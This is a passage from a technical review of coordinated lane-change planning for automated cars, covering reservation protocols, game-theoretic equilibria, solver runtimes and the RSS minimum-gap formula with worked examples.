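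A car can return to its old lane only if that lane is still free. Zhao and colleagues simulated lane changes in which the following driver in the target lane seemed to consent and then sped up, testing different speeds and accelerations. They did not simulate two cars trying to enter the middle lane at the same time. There were no collisions at 600 vehicles an hour, but at 1,200 an hour, 0.04% of lane changes ended in a collision. They attribute these collisions to situations with no escape, such as when the driver behind in the old lane thinks the lane change is over and closes the gap too early.

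Giving the space to the first car also requires the drivers to agree on which car was first. If two indicators come on within a fraction of a second, each driver may think the other signalled later, or may not have seen the other's signal.

### Claims and reservations

Hilscher and colleagues deal with both problems by separating the wish to change lanes from the right to do so. Each car has a reservation, a stretch of its lane that starts at the car's position and covers its length and braking distance. A lane change then takes four steps:

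1. The car claims a stretch of the same length in the neighbouring lane, much as a driver switches on an indicator.
2. It checks whether the claim overlaps any other car's claim or reservation. If so, it withdraws the claim and stays in its lane.
3. If there is no overlap, it turns the claim into a reservation. It now holds space in both lanes and starts to move across.
4. When it has finished the move, it gives up the reservation in its old lane.

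Reservations may not overlap, although claims may. This condition prevents all the dangerous moves in the table. If i and j want to swap, each car's claim overlaps the other's reservation, so both have to withdraw their claims. If i wants to follow j to the left, it has to wait until j has finished its move and released lane 2. If two cars want the middle lane, their claims overlap, so neither can reserve its space. For example, a claim from 0 to 80 metres and another from 20 to 100 metres overlap between 20 and 80 metres.

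Reserving both lanes also avoids the assumption that a lane change is instantaneous. Käfer and colleagues record a car as being in its new lane after 0.3 seconds. If the real move takes 4.5 seconds, the car may still be partly in the old lane when the planner gives that space to another car. With a double reservation, the car keeps its old space until it has fully left, so it can move back if something goes wrong. The reservation also forbids the driver behind from closing up early, a move that could lead to the collisions in Zhao and colleagues' simulations.

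A planner with time steps can use the same idea by counting a car in both lanes for as long as the real manoeuvre lasts (15 steps of 0.3 seconds in this example) and applying the gap rule in every lane that two cars share. It would then need no separate ban on swaps, because two cars that swap would share both lanes. If each car counted in both lanes only during the step in which it changes lanes, the result would be the ordinary gap rule plus the strict 2020 definition.

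Recent planning models often keep the simpler assumption that a car changes lanes within one time step. Käfer and colleagues assume this, as does *A Dynamic Bus Lane Strategy for Integrated Management* (2025), in which a control centre recommends when automated cars should enter a bus lane. The 2025 paper also requires a safe distance to the vehicles ahead and behind in the bus lane. Double reservations take up more road, because a car that needs 80 metres occupies 80 metres of both lanes for the whole manoeuvre and must keep its distance from the vehicles ahead in each.

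The overlap check also requires each car to have the braking distances of the others, which its sensors can't measure directly. In a second version of the method, Hilscher and colleagues assume that a car can detect only the physical size of its neighbours. The car therefore sends a request to a helper, a car behind it in the target lane that has its own braking distance. The helper accepts only if the claimed space is clear ahead of its own reservation and it isn't changing lanes itself. It then rejects requests from other cars until the move is over, so that two cars can't both get permission to move in ahead of it. If no helper answers within a set time, the car may change lanes only if it detects no potential helper and its claim still overlaps nothing.

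### Why a car must claim before it reserves

Two cars on either side of an empty lane can check it at the same instant, find it free and both reserve it. *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can happen even if each car reserves the lane immediately after checking it. Reserving immediately would be safe if only one car could act at a time, because the second car would see the first one's reservation, but cars have separate computers and can act simultaneously.

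A stricter check doesn't help, because neither car can detect whether the other is about to reserve the lane. The only way to rule out a double reservation would be to forbid each car from reserving the lane even when the other does nothing, and then no car could change lanes.

Each car announces its intention with a claim before it checks for conflicts. If two cars announce at once, each then sees the other's claim. If one announces later, it sees the earlier car's claim or reservation when it checks. Computer scientists have long used this principle, which goes back to an algorithm by Dekker, to keep two programs from using the same resource at once. Bochmann and colleagues find that the 2011 method also works when cars act simultaneously, although its original safety proof assumed that they act one at a time.

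To rule out a simultaneous swap, a car must keep its claim in place until every nearby car has had time to notice it, and only then turn it into a reservation. If a message can take half a second to arrive and be processed, a claim that lasts 0.2 seconds is almost useless. So is an indicator that a driver switches on while turning the wheel.

### Cars that block each other

If two claims overlap, both cars withdraw. If they then try again at the same moment, their claims overlap again, and this can go on forever. No collision occurs, but neither car changes lanes. Bochmann and colleagues propose that each car wait for a random time before claiming again, as transmitters did in ALOHA, an early radio network, when their messages collided. They also suggest that each car check for conflicts before making a claim, which would avoid many immediate withdrawals.

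Suppose each car picks a wait of one, two, three or four seconds at random, and needs less than a second to turn a claim into a reservation. The two cars pick the same wait one time in four. The chance that they do so five times in a row is about one in a thousand.

The traffic simulator of Nagel and colleagues has a related problem. If one lane is full and the other empty, all the cars move across together, then move back because the lane they left is now empty. The simulator breaks the pattern by rejecting one in a hundred lane changes at random.

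Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, looked for such endless blocking with UPPAAL, a program that checks every possible behavior of a model. The model had four lanes and three cars. Cars A and B were nearly level, on either side of lane 1, and both were trying to enter it. Car E was far enough away to change lanes at any time. The search confirmed that the reservations never overlapped, but it found two ways cars could fail to change lanes.

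In one of them, A and B made and withdrew claims endlessly without any time passing in the model, so even E never got a turn. Schwammberger fixed this by making each car spend a minimum time checking its claim. E could then always change lanes, but A and B could still block each other forever. Schwammberger therefore made each car wait between one and four time units after a failed claim, with the exact length left open. With this change, the program verified that A and B would each eventually get into lane 1.

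The "eventually" guarantee doesn't ensure fairness, because one car could still win far more often than the other. Schwammberger suggests that a car that has had its way often enough could let the other go first, or that each failed claim could carry a growing penalty. Larger groups of cars are also hard to check. The query that took under 2.7 seconds with three cars took 1,025 seconds with four and did not finish within a day with five. Adding lanes made little difference, and up to 16 caused no trouble.

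All the cars in this model travel at the same constant speed, so A and B cannot separate by changing speed. Real cars can, but a planner that minimises its own penalty may not make them do so. In the simulations of Fabiani and Grammatico, the penalty is 10 per step for being one lane away from the preferred lane, and x² for driving x metres per second off the preferred speed. Suppose that i and j are level, have the same preferred speed, and each have the other's lane as their preferred lane. The gap rule requires 30 metres, and the plan covers four steps of 3 seconds.

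If j holds its speed and lane, i must average 3.3 metres per second below its preferred speed for three steps to be 30 metres behind j by the last step. That carries a penalty of about 33 and gains one step in the preferred lane, worth 10. Changing lanes one step earlier carries a penalty of at least 50 and gains 20. The best plan for each vehicle is therefore to stay in its lane, so they may drive side by side in the wrong lanes each time they replan. With a horizon of eight steps, the three-step manoeuvre would gain five steps in the preferred lane, worth 50, and i would drop back.

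## How do several vehicles find plans that satisfy the shared rules?

Two cars driving side by side can get stuck in the wrong lanes because each car's planner minimises only that car's cost and treats the other car's plan as fixed. Käfer and colleagues, and Fabiani and Grammatico, model this as a game in which each car chooses a whole plan and affects the others only through the shared constraints. Both methods search for a joint plan in which no car can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. Such a plan satisfies the rules, but it isn't always the best one for the cars as a group.

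### Costs and equilibria

In Käfer and colleagues, the cost of a car's plan adds up four terms at every time step:

w_v (v − v*)² + w_z (z − z*)² + w_a a² + w_b b²

Here v* and z* are the preferred values of the car's speed v and lane z, and a is its acceleration. The variable b is 1 or −1 when the car changes lanes and 0 otherwise. The weights differ between cars. If w_v is 0.5, w_z is 10 and w_b is 8, the penalty is 8 per step for driving 4 metres per second below the preferred speed, 10 per step for being one lane away from the preferred lane, and 8 for each lane change.

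A car's best response is its cheapest feasible plan when the plans of all the others are held fixed. A joint feasible plan is a generalized Nash equilibrium if every car's plan is a best response to the rest. If x_i is car i's plan and J_i is its cost, the condition for every car is:

J_i(x_i) ≤ J_i(y_i) for every plan y_i that is feasible given the other cars' plans

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's options are fixed, and only the player's costs depend on what the other players choose. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, the options can depend on the other players' choices too. In the driving game, the options depend on those choices but the costs don't.

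### The total cost as a potential function

Take again car A in the right lane and car B level with it in the left lane, with room for one of them in the middle. Suppose that each car has just two plans, to stay or to move into the middle, with these costs:

| Joint plan | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Only A moves | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Only B moves | 12 | 6 | 18 |
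| Both move | – | – | Not feasible |

If A switches from staying to moving while B stays, A's cost falls by 8. B's cost doesn't change, so the total also falls by 8. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022) prove the general case in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. When one car changes its plan, every other car's term in the sum cancels out, so the total changes by exactly as much as that car's cost. A quantity with this property is called a potential function. A best response never raises the cost of the car that makes it, so it never raises the total.

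So cars that keep improving their plans one at a time can never return to an earlier set of plans. Fabiani and Grammatico let a car change its plan only if the change saves at least a small amount, ε. If the total starts at 21 and can't fall below zero, and ε is 0.5, there can be at most 42 changes. When the cars stop, none can save 0.5 or more by changing only its own plan, which makes the result an approximate equilibrium. In their simulations ε is a trillionth, which makes the bound almost useless for estimating the running time, but the cars stop after a few rounds.

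### Taking turns

The procedure is called iterated best response. In the example it runs as follows:

1. The cars start from a joint plan that meets every constraint, such as both staying.
2. A's planner holds B's plan fixed and finds that moving is cheaper. A adopts the new plan and sends it to B.
3. B's planner holds A's new plan fixed. The middle lane no longer has room, so B stays.
4. A's planner finds nothing cheaper, and the procedure ends with a total of 13.

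If B goes first, B gets the space and the total cost is 18. Both results are equilibria. To lower the total from 18 to 13, B would have to give up the space, which would raise B's cost from 6 to 9. B's planner would not choose that, even though A's cost would fall by 8.

The joint plan with the lowest total is always an equilibrium, because any car that could still do better by changing its own plan alone would lower the total further. But Fabiani and Grammatico point out that an equilibrium need not have the lowest total. It can even be worse for every car than some other joint plan. This can happen in the earlier example of two side-by-side cars that prefer each other's lanes, where a car that drops back alone incurs a penalty of about 33 and gains 10. If one car instead slows by 1.7 metres per second while the other speeds up by the same amount, they are 20 metres apart when the plan's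 last step begins and have reached the 30-metre minimum gap when it ends. They can then change lanes in that step, provided that the ban on swaps covers only cars within 5 metres of each other, as intended in the paper. Each car incurs a penalty of about 8 and gains 10. Iterated best response can't find this plan from the side-by-side one, because neither car benefits from making its change alone.

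Meng, Huang and Ma (2024) measured both effects in *A Universal Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Approach in Structured Roads*. In their overtaking scenario, four cars with starting speeds of about 8 to 18 metres per second share a two-lane road. The average final cost per car was 2.7 when the rear car updated first, and 2.0 when cars that were slow or near the front went first. The calculation was also quicker with the second order.

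They also compared the equilibrium with the joint plan of lowest total cost, which they found by solving one large problem for all the cars together:

| Scenario | Cost of equilibrium | Cost of best joint plan | Time for equilibrium | Time for best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 11.0 | 7.8 | 3.03 s | 8.85 s |
| Roundabout | 35.6 | 34.7 | 2.68 s | 32.40 s |
| Intersection without signals | 44.5 | 41.9 | 6.83 s | 69.13 s |

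Meng and colleagues call the differences in cost slight, but the equilibrium's cost is 41% higher in the overtaking scenario. They suggest that a smaller ε would narrow the difference, but it might not, because ε only limits how much any car could reduce its cost by changing its own plan alone. The outcome with a total of 18 in the example above is an exact equilibrium, so it remains an equilibrium however small ε is.

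### Choosing among equilibria

The best joint plan is itself an equilibrium, so a planner can avoid the question of who goes first by minimising the total directly. In *Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints*, Khayyat, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) do this for four cars on fixed paths through a roundabout. Their planner chooses only the cars' speeds and which car goes first in each pair whose paths conflict. There are four such pairs, which gives 16 combinations. Two of these are impossible because they are circular: car 1 has to go before car 2, car 2 before car 3, and car 3 before car 1.

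The researchers ran the other 14 combinations one by one. The time until all the cars had left the roundabout ranged from 10.4 to 31.3 seconds, so a poor passing order can triple it. When the planner was free to choose the order, it found the 10.4-second solution.

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that lets the user choose the overall cost used to rank the equilibria. An outer search extends joint plans step by step, starting with the most promising candidates. An inner search checks whether any vehicle could do better by changing only its own plan, and the planner discards candidates where one could. At a simulated crossroads, giving more weight to one car's cost selects the equilibrium in which that car crosses first. The weights can therefore express a right of way, but someone still has to choose them.

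### Solving one car's problem

Iterated best response replaces one large problem with many small ones, which Fabiani and Grammatico solve as mixed-integer programs. Solvers for such programs generally use branch and bound. The solver first lets the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the objective value, the quantity it is minimizing. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, such as the one that records whether another car is ahead or behind, and solves the problem once with that variable set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If a branch has a lower bound of 50 and the solver already has a complete plan with a value of 45, it can drop the branch. In the worst case, though, each additional on/off variable doubles the number of branches.

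Käfer and colleagues treat the best response as the lowest-penalty path through their graph of free intervals. On an ordinary road map, finding the shortest path is easy because every link has a fixed length. In this graph, the penalty for a link depends on the speed and acceleration the planner chooses for it, and the car's position in one interval limits which positions it can reach in the next. Researchers call this a graph of convex sets, and finding the lowest-penalty path through one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

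Käfer and colleagues therefore solve only the relaxed version of the problem, in which a plan may use a fraction of a link. The relaxed problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution without branching. If every link in that solution has the value 0 or 1, the relaxation is tight, and the solution is the car's true best response.

If the relaxation isn't tight, the solution is a mixture of paths. Half of the car might pass a lorry on the left and half on the right. The standard relaxation requires the positions of two half-paths to match only on average where they meet, so one half may arrive at 110 metres and the other at 130, and both may continue from 120. The mixture can therefore have a lower cost than any plan a real car could follow. The planner has to extract a single path from it, and that path may have a higher cost than the true best response. According to Käfer and colleagues,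 this can happen when costs are symmetric, as when passing on either side is equally good.

The relaxed solution is still a useful check because no real plan can have a lower cost. If its cost is 40 and the extracted path's cost is 42, the path's cost is at most 2 above that of the best response. Käfer and colleagues prove a similar result for the whole game. If every update is within some fixed amount of the true best response, then in the long run no car can lower its cost by more than that amount by changing only its own plan. They acknowledge that this amount is hard to establish in advance.

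The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the other updates in a round don't raise the total. An inexact best response can cost more than the plan it replaces, and the algorithm adopts it anyway. Fabiani and Grammatico's rule of keeping the old plan unless the new one lowers the cost by at least ε would fix this. The changes would then have to stop, and no car could lower its cost by more than the fixed amount plus ε.

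Käfer and colleagues found the relaxation to be very tight in all their simulations. They also ran 100 random scenarios with four cars on three lanes, and the total cost fell with each round. These runs support the theory of the potential function, but Käfer and colleagues did not compute the best joint plan, so we can't tell how close the results came to it.

### How long the calculation takes

Fabiani and Grammatico reported in 2018 that with more cars, planning took more iterations and each iteration took longer. Two cars needed 4 iterations at about 15 milliseconds each, six cars needed 18 at 56 milliseconds, and nine cars needed 27 at 69 milliseconds. In their 2020 simulation, with the larger set of constraints, nine cars again needed 27 iterations, at about 70 milliseconds each. The cars started side by side in rows on three lanes, and each had a random target lane and speed.

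Käfer and colleagues simulated six cars on four lanes, one of which ended, so two cars had to merge. The method took only 2 iterations but 297 seconds of computing on a laptop.

The two papers count iterations differently. In Fabiani and Grammatico, one car updates its plan per iteration, so 27 iterations involve 27 single-car problems and take about 1.9 seconds in total. In Käfer and colleagues, every car updates once per iteration, so 2 iterations involve 12 single-car problems, at about 25 seconds each. Their plans are also much more detailed, with 30 steps of 0.3 seconds, compared with four steps of 3 seconds in Fabiani and Grammatico. The figures therefore don't show that graphs of convex sets are slower than mixed-integer programs on the same problem.

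The 2026 method is far from real-time use. It takes 297 seconds to compute a plan that covers about nine seconds. To replan at every 0.3-second step, it would have to be about a thousand times faster. Käfer and colleagues rebuild each car's whole graph at every update, even though most of it has not changed, and they expect to save time by reusing the unchanged part.

The 1.9 seconds from 2020 fit within one 3-second step but don't include communication. The cars have to update in turn, and each must receive the latest plans before it starts. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, 27 exchanges would add 1.35 seconds and bring the total to 3.25 seconds, longer than the step. Cars too far apart to share a constraint could update at the same time, which would help on a long stretch of road but not in a dense group.

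Engle and colleagues report solutions within seconds for simulated scale-model cars, but say that the computing demands currently rule out real-time feedback control. Whether real-time planning is possible depends on how much the planner has to decide. Khayyat and colleagues needed 4.62 seconds of computing for their 10.4-second drive through the roundabout. If the planner solved a new problem at every 0.1-second step, that is about 44 milliseconds per problem, which is fast enough on average. Without the variables that fix the passing order for each pair of cars, the same drive took 15.83 seconds of computing, which is too slow. However, the cars in this test could not choose their lanes, and lane choice is a large part of why motorway planning is hard.

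### When there is no feasible plan

Iterated best response must start from a joint plan that satisfies every constraint. Each update then keeps the constraints satisfied, so the cars can stop calculating at a deadline and use the plan they have. Finding the first plan can be difficult. Having every car hold its speed and lane works only if no car is catching up with another. For example, a car travelling at 35 metres per second, 60 metres behind one travelling at 25, would break a 30-metre minimum gap after three seconds.

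Meng and colleagues drop this requirement and start from random plans that may contain collisions. In each round, the cars whose plans conflict with the fewest others update first. The order matters more here, because a car may have no feasible plan until another has changed its own. In one of their examples, a fast car comes up behind two slower cars that occupy both lanes. The fast car has no feasible plan until one of the slower cars plans to overtake the other, which opens up a lane. Braking is not always an alternative in their simulations, because no car may drop below 60% of its initial speed. For example, a car that starts at 18 metres per second cannot slow down enough to follow one doing 8.

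The method succeeded in 22 of 25 overtaking runs and in all the roundabout and intersection runs. Because it starts from infeasible plans, they may still contain a collision if time runs out before it finishes.

The planner must also find a feasible plan every time it replans. In the open-loop version of Fabiani and Grammatico's method, the cars carry out the whole plan before replanning. In the closed-loop version, they carry out only the first step and then replan. To reduce communication, each car sends only its next step, and the others estimate the rest. These estimates restrict the set of feasible plans, and Fabiani and Grammatico assume that at least one joint plan remains. Even then, they guarantee only that the next step is feasible.

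The two versions were compared in a scenario where one car joins a column of cars just as another leaves it. The joining car got in at the third step with the closed-loop version and at the fourth with the open-loop version, in which cars share full plans. With full plans, the joining car started from a cautious plan to slow down, and the leaving car then had to respect the constraints over the whole horizon. Sharing less information made the merge 3 seconds faster, but the resulting guarantee covers a much shorter time.

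A plan can satisfy every constraint now and still leave a vehicle with no feasible plan later. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and must stop within 120 metres to keep its minimum gap from a stationary queue. It plans 3 seconds ahead. Holding its speed for 3 seconds is feasible because it would cover only 90 metres. After one second at that speed, it has 90 metres left, so holding its speed is still just feasible. After another second, it has 60 metres left, but even with full braking it would cover 67.5 metres in the next 3 seconds, so no feasible plan remains.

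A planner is recursively feasible if having a feasible plan now guarantees that it will have one the next time it replans. Designers usually ensure this by constraining how a plan may end. In the example, every plan would have to end with enough room to stop. Holding 30 metres per second for 3 seconds leaves only 30 metres, and stopping from that speed takes 90, so the planner would reject that plan at the start. It could accept a plan that holds the speed for one second and then brakes, because the car would end at 20 metres per second with 40 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

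The joint plan for a group of cars could be required to end in a state where any two cars in the same lane are at least the minimum gap apart and no car is faster than the one ahead of it. The cars could then extend the plan by keeping their speeds and lanes for as long as the road allows. Neither Käfer and colleagues nor Fabiani and Grammatico include such a condition.

This condition also provides a fallback. The car stores its last feasible plan, including the safe manoeuvre at its end. If the solver fails or runs out of time, the car follows what remains of that plan. The group's remaining plans also serve as a feasible starting point for the next calculation. This depends on every car keeping to its plan. If another driver cuts in, the stored plan may no longer be feasible.

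### Penalties and ranked rules

When a planner can't satisfy a constraint, it can choose the least bad plan by turning the constraint into a penalty. Liu and colleagues add a collision penalty to the objective each car minimizes, and show that the game keeps its potential function if the penalty is symmetric, meaning that it is the same for both cars in a pair. The potential function then counts each pair's penalty once. If one car moves closer and the penalty rises by 10, that car's objective and the potential function both rise by 10. This formula would no longer work if the penalty were 10 for the car behind and 2 for the car in front. But symmetry fits poorly with traffic law, which makes keeping the gap mainly the duty of the driver behind.

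Khayyat and colleagues object that a penalty would have to grow without limit to guarantee that cars avoid collisions. This is true if the penalty is proportional to the square of the shortfall in the gap. Suppose a car chooses the plan with the lowest score, and its score falls by 2 for every metre it moves inside the minimum gap but rises by a penalty of ρx² for a shortfall of x metres. The score is lowest at a shortfall of 1/ρ metres, which is 1 metre if ρ is 1 and 1 centimetre if ρ is 100, but never zero. A penalty of ρx removes the shortfall as soon as ρ exceeds 2, but to use it an engineer has to know the most that moving a metre closer could ever lower a car's score.

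Ranked rules, like the one Hasanzadeh and colleagues use for their target gaps, avoid this problem because they don't allow any loss of safety in exchange for speed. They can have more than two levels, such as avoiding contact first, then restoring the minimum gap, then returning to the preferred speed. Each level generally requires the car to solve another planning problem when it has the least time to do so.

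### When the other drivers don't share their plans

To compute a best response, a car needs the other cars' plans but not their cost functions. Fabiani and Grammatico assume that the cars communicate without delay or loss. If A's new plan reaches B late, B's planner still uses the old plan, in which A stays in its lane, and assigns the middle lane to B as well. The joint plan is then infeasible, even though both cars calculated correctly. To prevent this, the cars would need to confirm that each update has arrived before the next car takes its turn.

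Human drivers don't send plans, so the simplest approach is to predict a driver's path and treat it as fixed. Engle and colleagues warn that this can make a car too cautious, because people adjust to what the car does. If the planner assumes that nobody will make room in dense traffic, every gap may look too short for the car to ever merge.

The alternative is for one car's computer to solve the game alone. Its planner estimates the other drivers' costs, which it now needs because it has to calculate their responses itself. It then computes an equilibrium for everyone and carries out its own car's part. Even if the estimates are good, the car and another driver may settle on different equilibria. In the earlier example, A's planner may choose the equilibrium in which A moves, while B's driver follows the one in which B moves. Each choice is reasonable, but together they cause a collision.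 Engle and colleagues propose that every vehicle choose the equilibrium that minimises the same overall cost, but a human driver has no such formula to follow.

Liu and colleagues have each car carry out only the first step of its plan and then solve the game again from the new positions, so a wrong guess about another driver doesn't last for the whole plan. When the surrounding vehicles did not account for safety, their planner was more robust than one trained by reinforcement learning and one based on control barrier functions, which restrict a car's actions to keep it within a safe set of states. Replanning can correct a wrong guess only if the car still has room to react when the mistake becomes apparent.

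## How large must the gap be if the car ahead may brake without warning?

A car that follows another without knowing its plan must leave enough room to stop even if the car ahead brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculated this gap in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the paper that introduced RSS at Mobileye. They consider two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. The front car suddenly brakes. The rear car, which may be speeding up at that moment, takes some time to react and then brakes to a stop.

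### Three distances

The gap depends on the speeds of the rear and front cars, v_r and v_f, and on four parameters:

- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will apply after that.
- b_f is the hardest braking the rear car allows for from the front car.

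While the rear car reacts, it travels at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Braking to a stop from that speed takes (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r). The front car travels v_f² / (2b_f) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much more room. The minimum gap is therefore:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The gap runs from bumper to bumper, so it doesn't include the cars' lengths.

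Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, and the rear car has a response time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². If it does, it travels 31 metres and reaches 32 m/s before it starts braking. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 128 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 56 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls to 64 metres and the minimum gap falls to about 39 metres. The Highway Code's two-second gap, which is 60 metres at this speed, is between these two minimum gaps.

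The table shows how the gap changes with the braking rates alone:

| Front car's braking | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 84 m | 41 m | 20 m |
| 8 m/s² | 103 m | 60 m | 39 m |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m | 71 m | 50 m |
| Stops dead | 159 m | 116 m | 95 m |

The largest gap is eight times the smallest, although the speeds, response time and acceleration are the same in every row. The bottom row corresponds to the Highway Code's stricter measure, the overall stopping distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this measure as a general rule because every driver would have to treat the car ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

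The other parameters also affect the gap, but less. If the rear car never accelerates while reacting, the required gap falls from 103 metres to 86. Hasuo quotes an example with the same acceleration and braking rates as the 103-metre case but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which gives 70 metres. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar formula with a 0.75-second reaction, braking rates of 4 and 7 m/s², no acceleration and a 2-metre gap at standstill. At 30 metres per second, it gives 73 metres.

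Unlike the two-second rule, the formula also depends on the front car's speed. If the front car is travelling at only 10 metres per second, the minimum gap grows from 103 metres to 153, while the rear car still travels 60 metres in two seconds.

### When the rear car has the better brakes

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This works if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, because once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

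Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s², with the other values as before. The car stops after 95 metres and the lorry after 90, so the formula gives a gap of 5 metres. But one second after the lorry starts to brake, the car is travelling at 32 m/s and the lorry at 25 m/s. The car needs another 2.3 seconds to slow to the lorry's speed, and by then it has closed 11.7 metres on the lorry in all. With a 5-metre gap it would already have hit the lorry, even though their stopping distances imply that it would stop behind it.

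Koopman and colleagues therefore add a second calculation for such pairs, of how much the gap shrinks before the two cars reach the same speed. The minimum gap is the larger of the two results, here 11.7 metres. A planner that uses measured braking rates instead of cautious ones needs this correction, because its own car will often have the better brakes.

### Who has to act

When the gap falls below d_min, RSS calls the situation dangerous and prescribes a proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops, it may not set off again until then. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that responds this way will not hit the front car, provided the front car keeps to its braking limit and doesn't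 reverse.

The rate b_r is the braking the car commits to, which can be well below what its brakes can do. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. An automated car could commit to 8 m/s² and follow at 39 metres, but then every proper response would be an emergency stop, and the driver behind would have to cope with it. A car that commits to 4 m/s² but can brake at 8 also has braking in reserve. Suppose it follows at 103 metres and the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle 20 metres in front of it. The stationary vehicle is now about 127 metres away, less than the 159 metres the formula requires, but the following car can still stop in time by braking at 5.3 m/s².

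The rule does not require the front car to speed up when another vehicle approaches quickly from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that such a requirement would lead to contradictions, because the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind while braking for the one ahead. Under their rule, a car can calculate an acceleration limit for each vehicle separately and obey the strictest.

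In the planning papers by Käfer and colleagues and by Fabiani and Grammatico, the minimum-gap constraint applies to both cars. Suppose two cars are exactly the minimum gap apart at 30 metres per second, and the front car detects debris on the road. Until the rear car replaces its plan to hold its speed, the front car's planner must reject any plan to slow down, whereas RSS lets the front car brake at once.

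### Why a few metres can be enough in a shared plan

A fixed gap of a few metres is adequate only while both cars keep to the shared plan. If two cars are travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed, and the front one brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear one accelerates at 2 m/s², they collide after one second at a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h).

The same formula gives a gap of 3.8 metres when its assumptions are close to those of a shared plan, with a response time of 0.1 seconds and both cars braking at 8 m/s². A radio message sent as the front car starts to brake could make such a response time possible, but it would not make both cars brake equally hard. If the rear car manages only 7 m/s², the gap has to be 11.9 metres. Cars driving this close together would therefore have to share their braking capabilities as well as their plans.

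### A derivation: the braking distance in an optimiser

Neither Käfer and colleagues nor Fabiani and Grammatico use braking distances in their constraints. The following derivation shows what would change if a similar planner used them. It holds the other cars' plans fixed and ignores car lengths.

Take first a planner that controls the rear car. It knows the front car's position s_f and speed v_f at every step, so it can put everything known on the right:

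s_r + ρv_r + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) ≤ s_f + v_f² / (2b_f) − ½aρ²

The left side is a convex function of the rear car's position and speed, meaning its graph curves upwards. The points where such a function stays below a fixed value form a convex set, so the follower's condition is convex. Solvers that accept quadratic constraints can use it directly, and those that need linear constraints can replace the curve with straight lines joining points on it. These lines overestimate the braking distance, so the plan stays safe. With b_r at 4 m/s² and a line from 20 to 30 m/s, the overestimate is at most 3.1 metres.

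If the planner controls the front car and the rear car's plan is fixed, the condition becomes:

s_f + v_f² / (2b_f) ≥ R

Here R is the position where the rear car would stop. The curved term is now on the larger side of the inequality, so the allowed set is not convex. In the earlier example, with the rear car at position 0, R is 159 metres. The front car may be stationary at 159 metres, or travelling at 30 metres per second at 103 metres. Halfway between these two states, it would be travelling at 15 metres per second at 131 metres. At that speed it must be at 145 metres or beyond, so the average of two allowed states breaks the rule.

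A conservative linear substitute uses the tangent to the curve at some reference speed w, such as the speed in the previous plan. A curve that bends upwards never falls below its tangent, so v_f² is at least 2wv_f − w², and the planner can require:

s_f + (2wv_f − w²) / (2b_f) ≥ R

Any plan that meets this condition also meets the original one, but the gap must be larger by (v_f − w)² / (2b_f). If w is 30 m/s and b_f is 8 m/s², the extra gap is 1.6 metres for a plan that slows to 25 m/s and 14 metres for one that slows to 15 m/s. Updating w after each new plan reduces the extra gap.

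A planner that follows RSS's division of duties can omit the front car's condition while it stays in its lane, and needs it mainly when it moves in ahead of another vehicle. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) imposes only the follower's condition. To plan efficiently, its controller predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed, but at every step of the planning horizon it keeps a gap that would still be long enough if that car braked instead.

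### Is the gap too long for dense traffic?

A lane of 4.5-metre cars travelling at 30 metres per second can carry about 1,000 cars an hour with gaps of 103 metres, almost 1,700 with gaps of two seconds, and about 2,500 with gaps of 39 metres. A motorway full of cautious automated cars could therefore carry far less traffic than one full of people who keep to the two-second rule, and many people drive closer than that.

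Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for b_f covers more of what real cars can do but makes driving extremely defensive. They want regulators to set reasonable values, so that every driver, human or robotic, may rely on the same assumptions. They also expect automated cars to react faster and brake more effectively than people, which would justify assuming a shorter response time and a higher b_r. The gap also shrinks quickly at lower speeds. With the cautious braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², it is 23 metres at 10 metres per second.

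This answers part of the objection, but shorter gaps also depend on how hard the car can brake. In the example, reducing the response time from 1 second to 0.3 shortens the gap by 33 metres, while raising b_r from 4 to 8 m/s² shortens it by 64. Faster computers alone won't bring the gap down to what drivers are used to in heavy traffic.

### Wet roads, slopes and worn brakes

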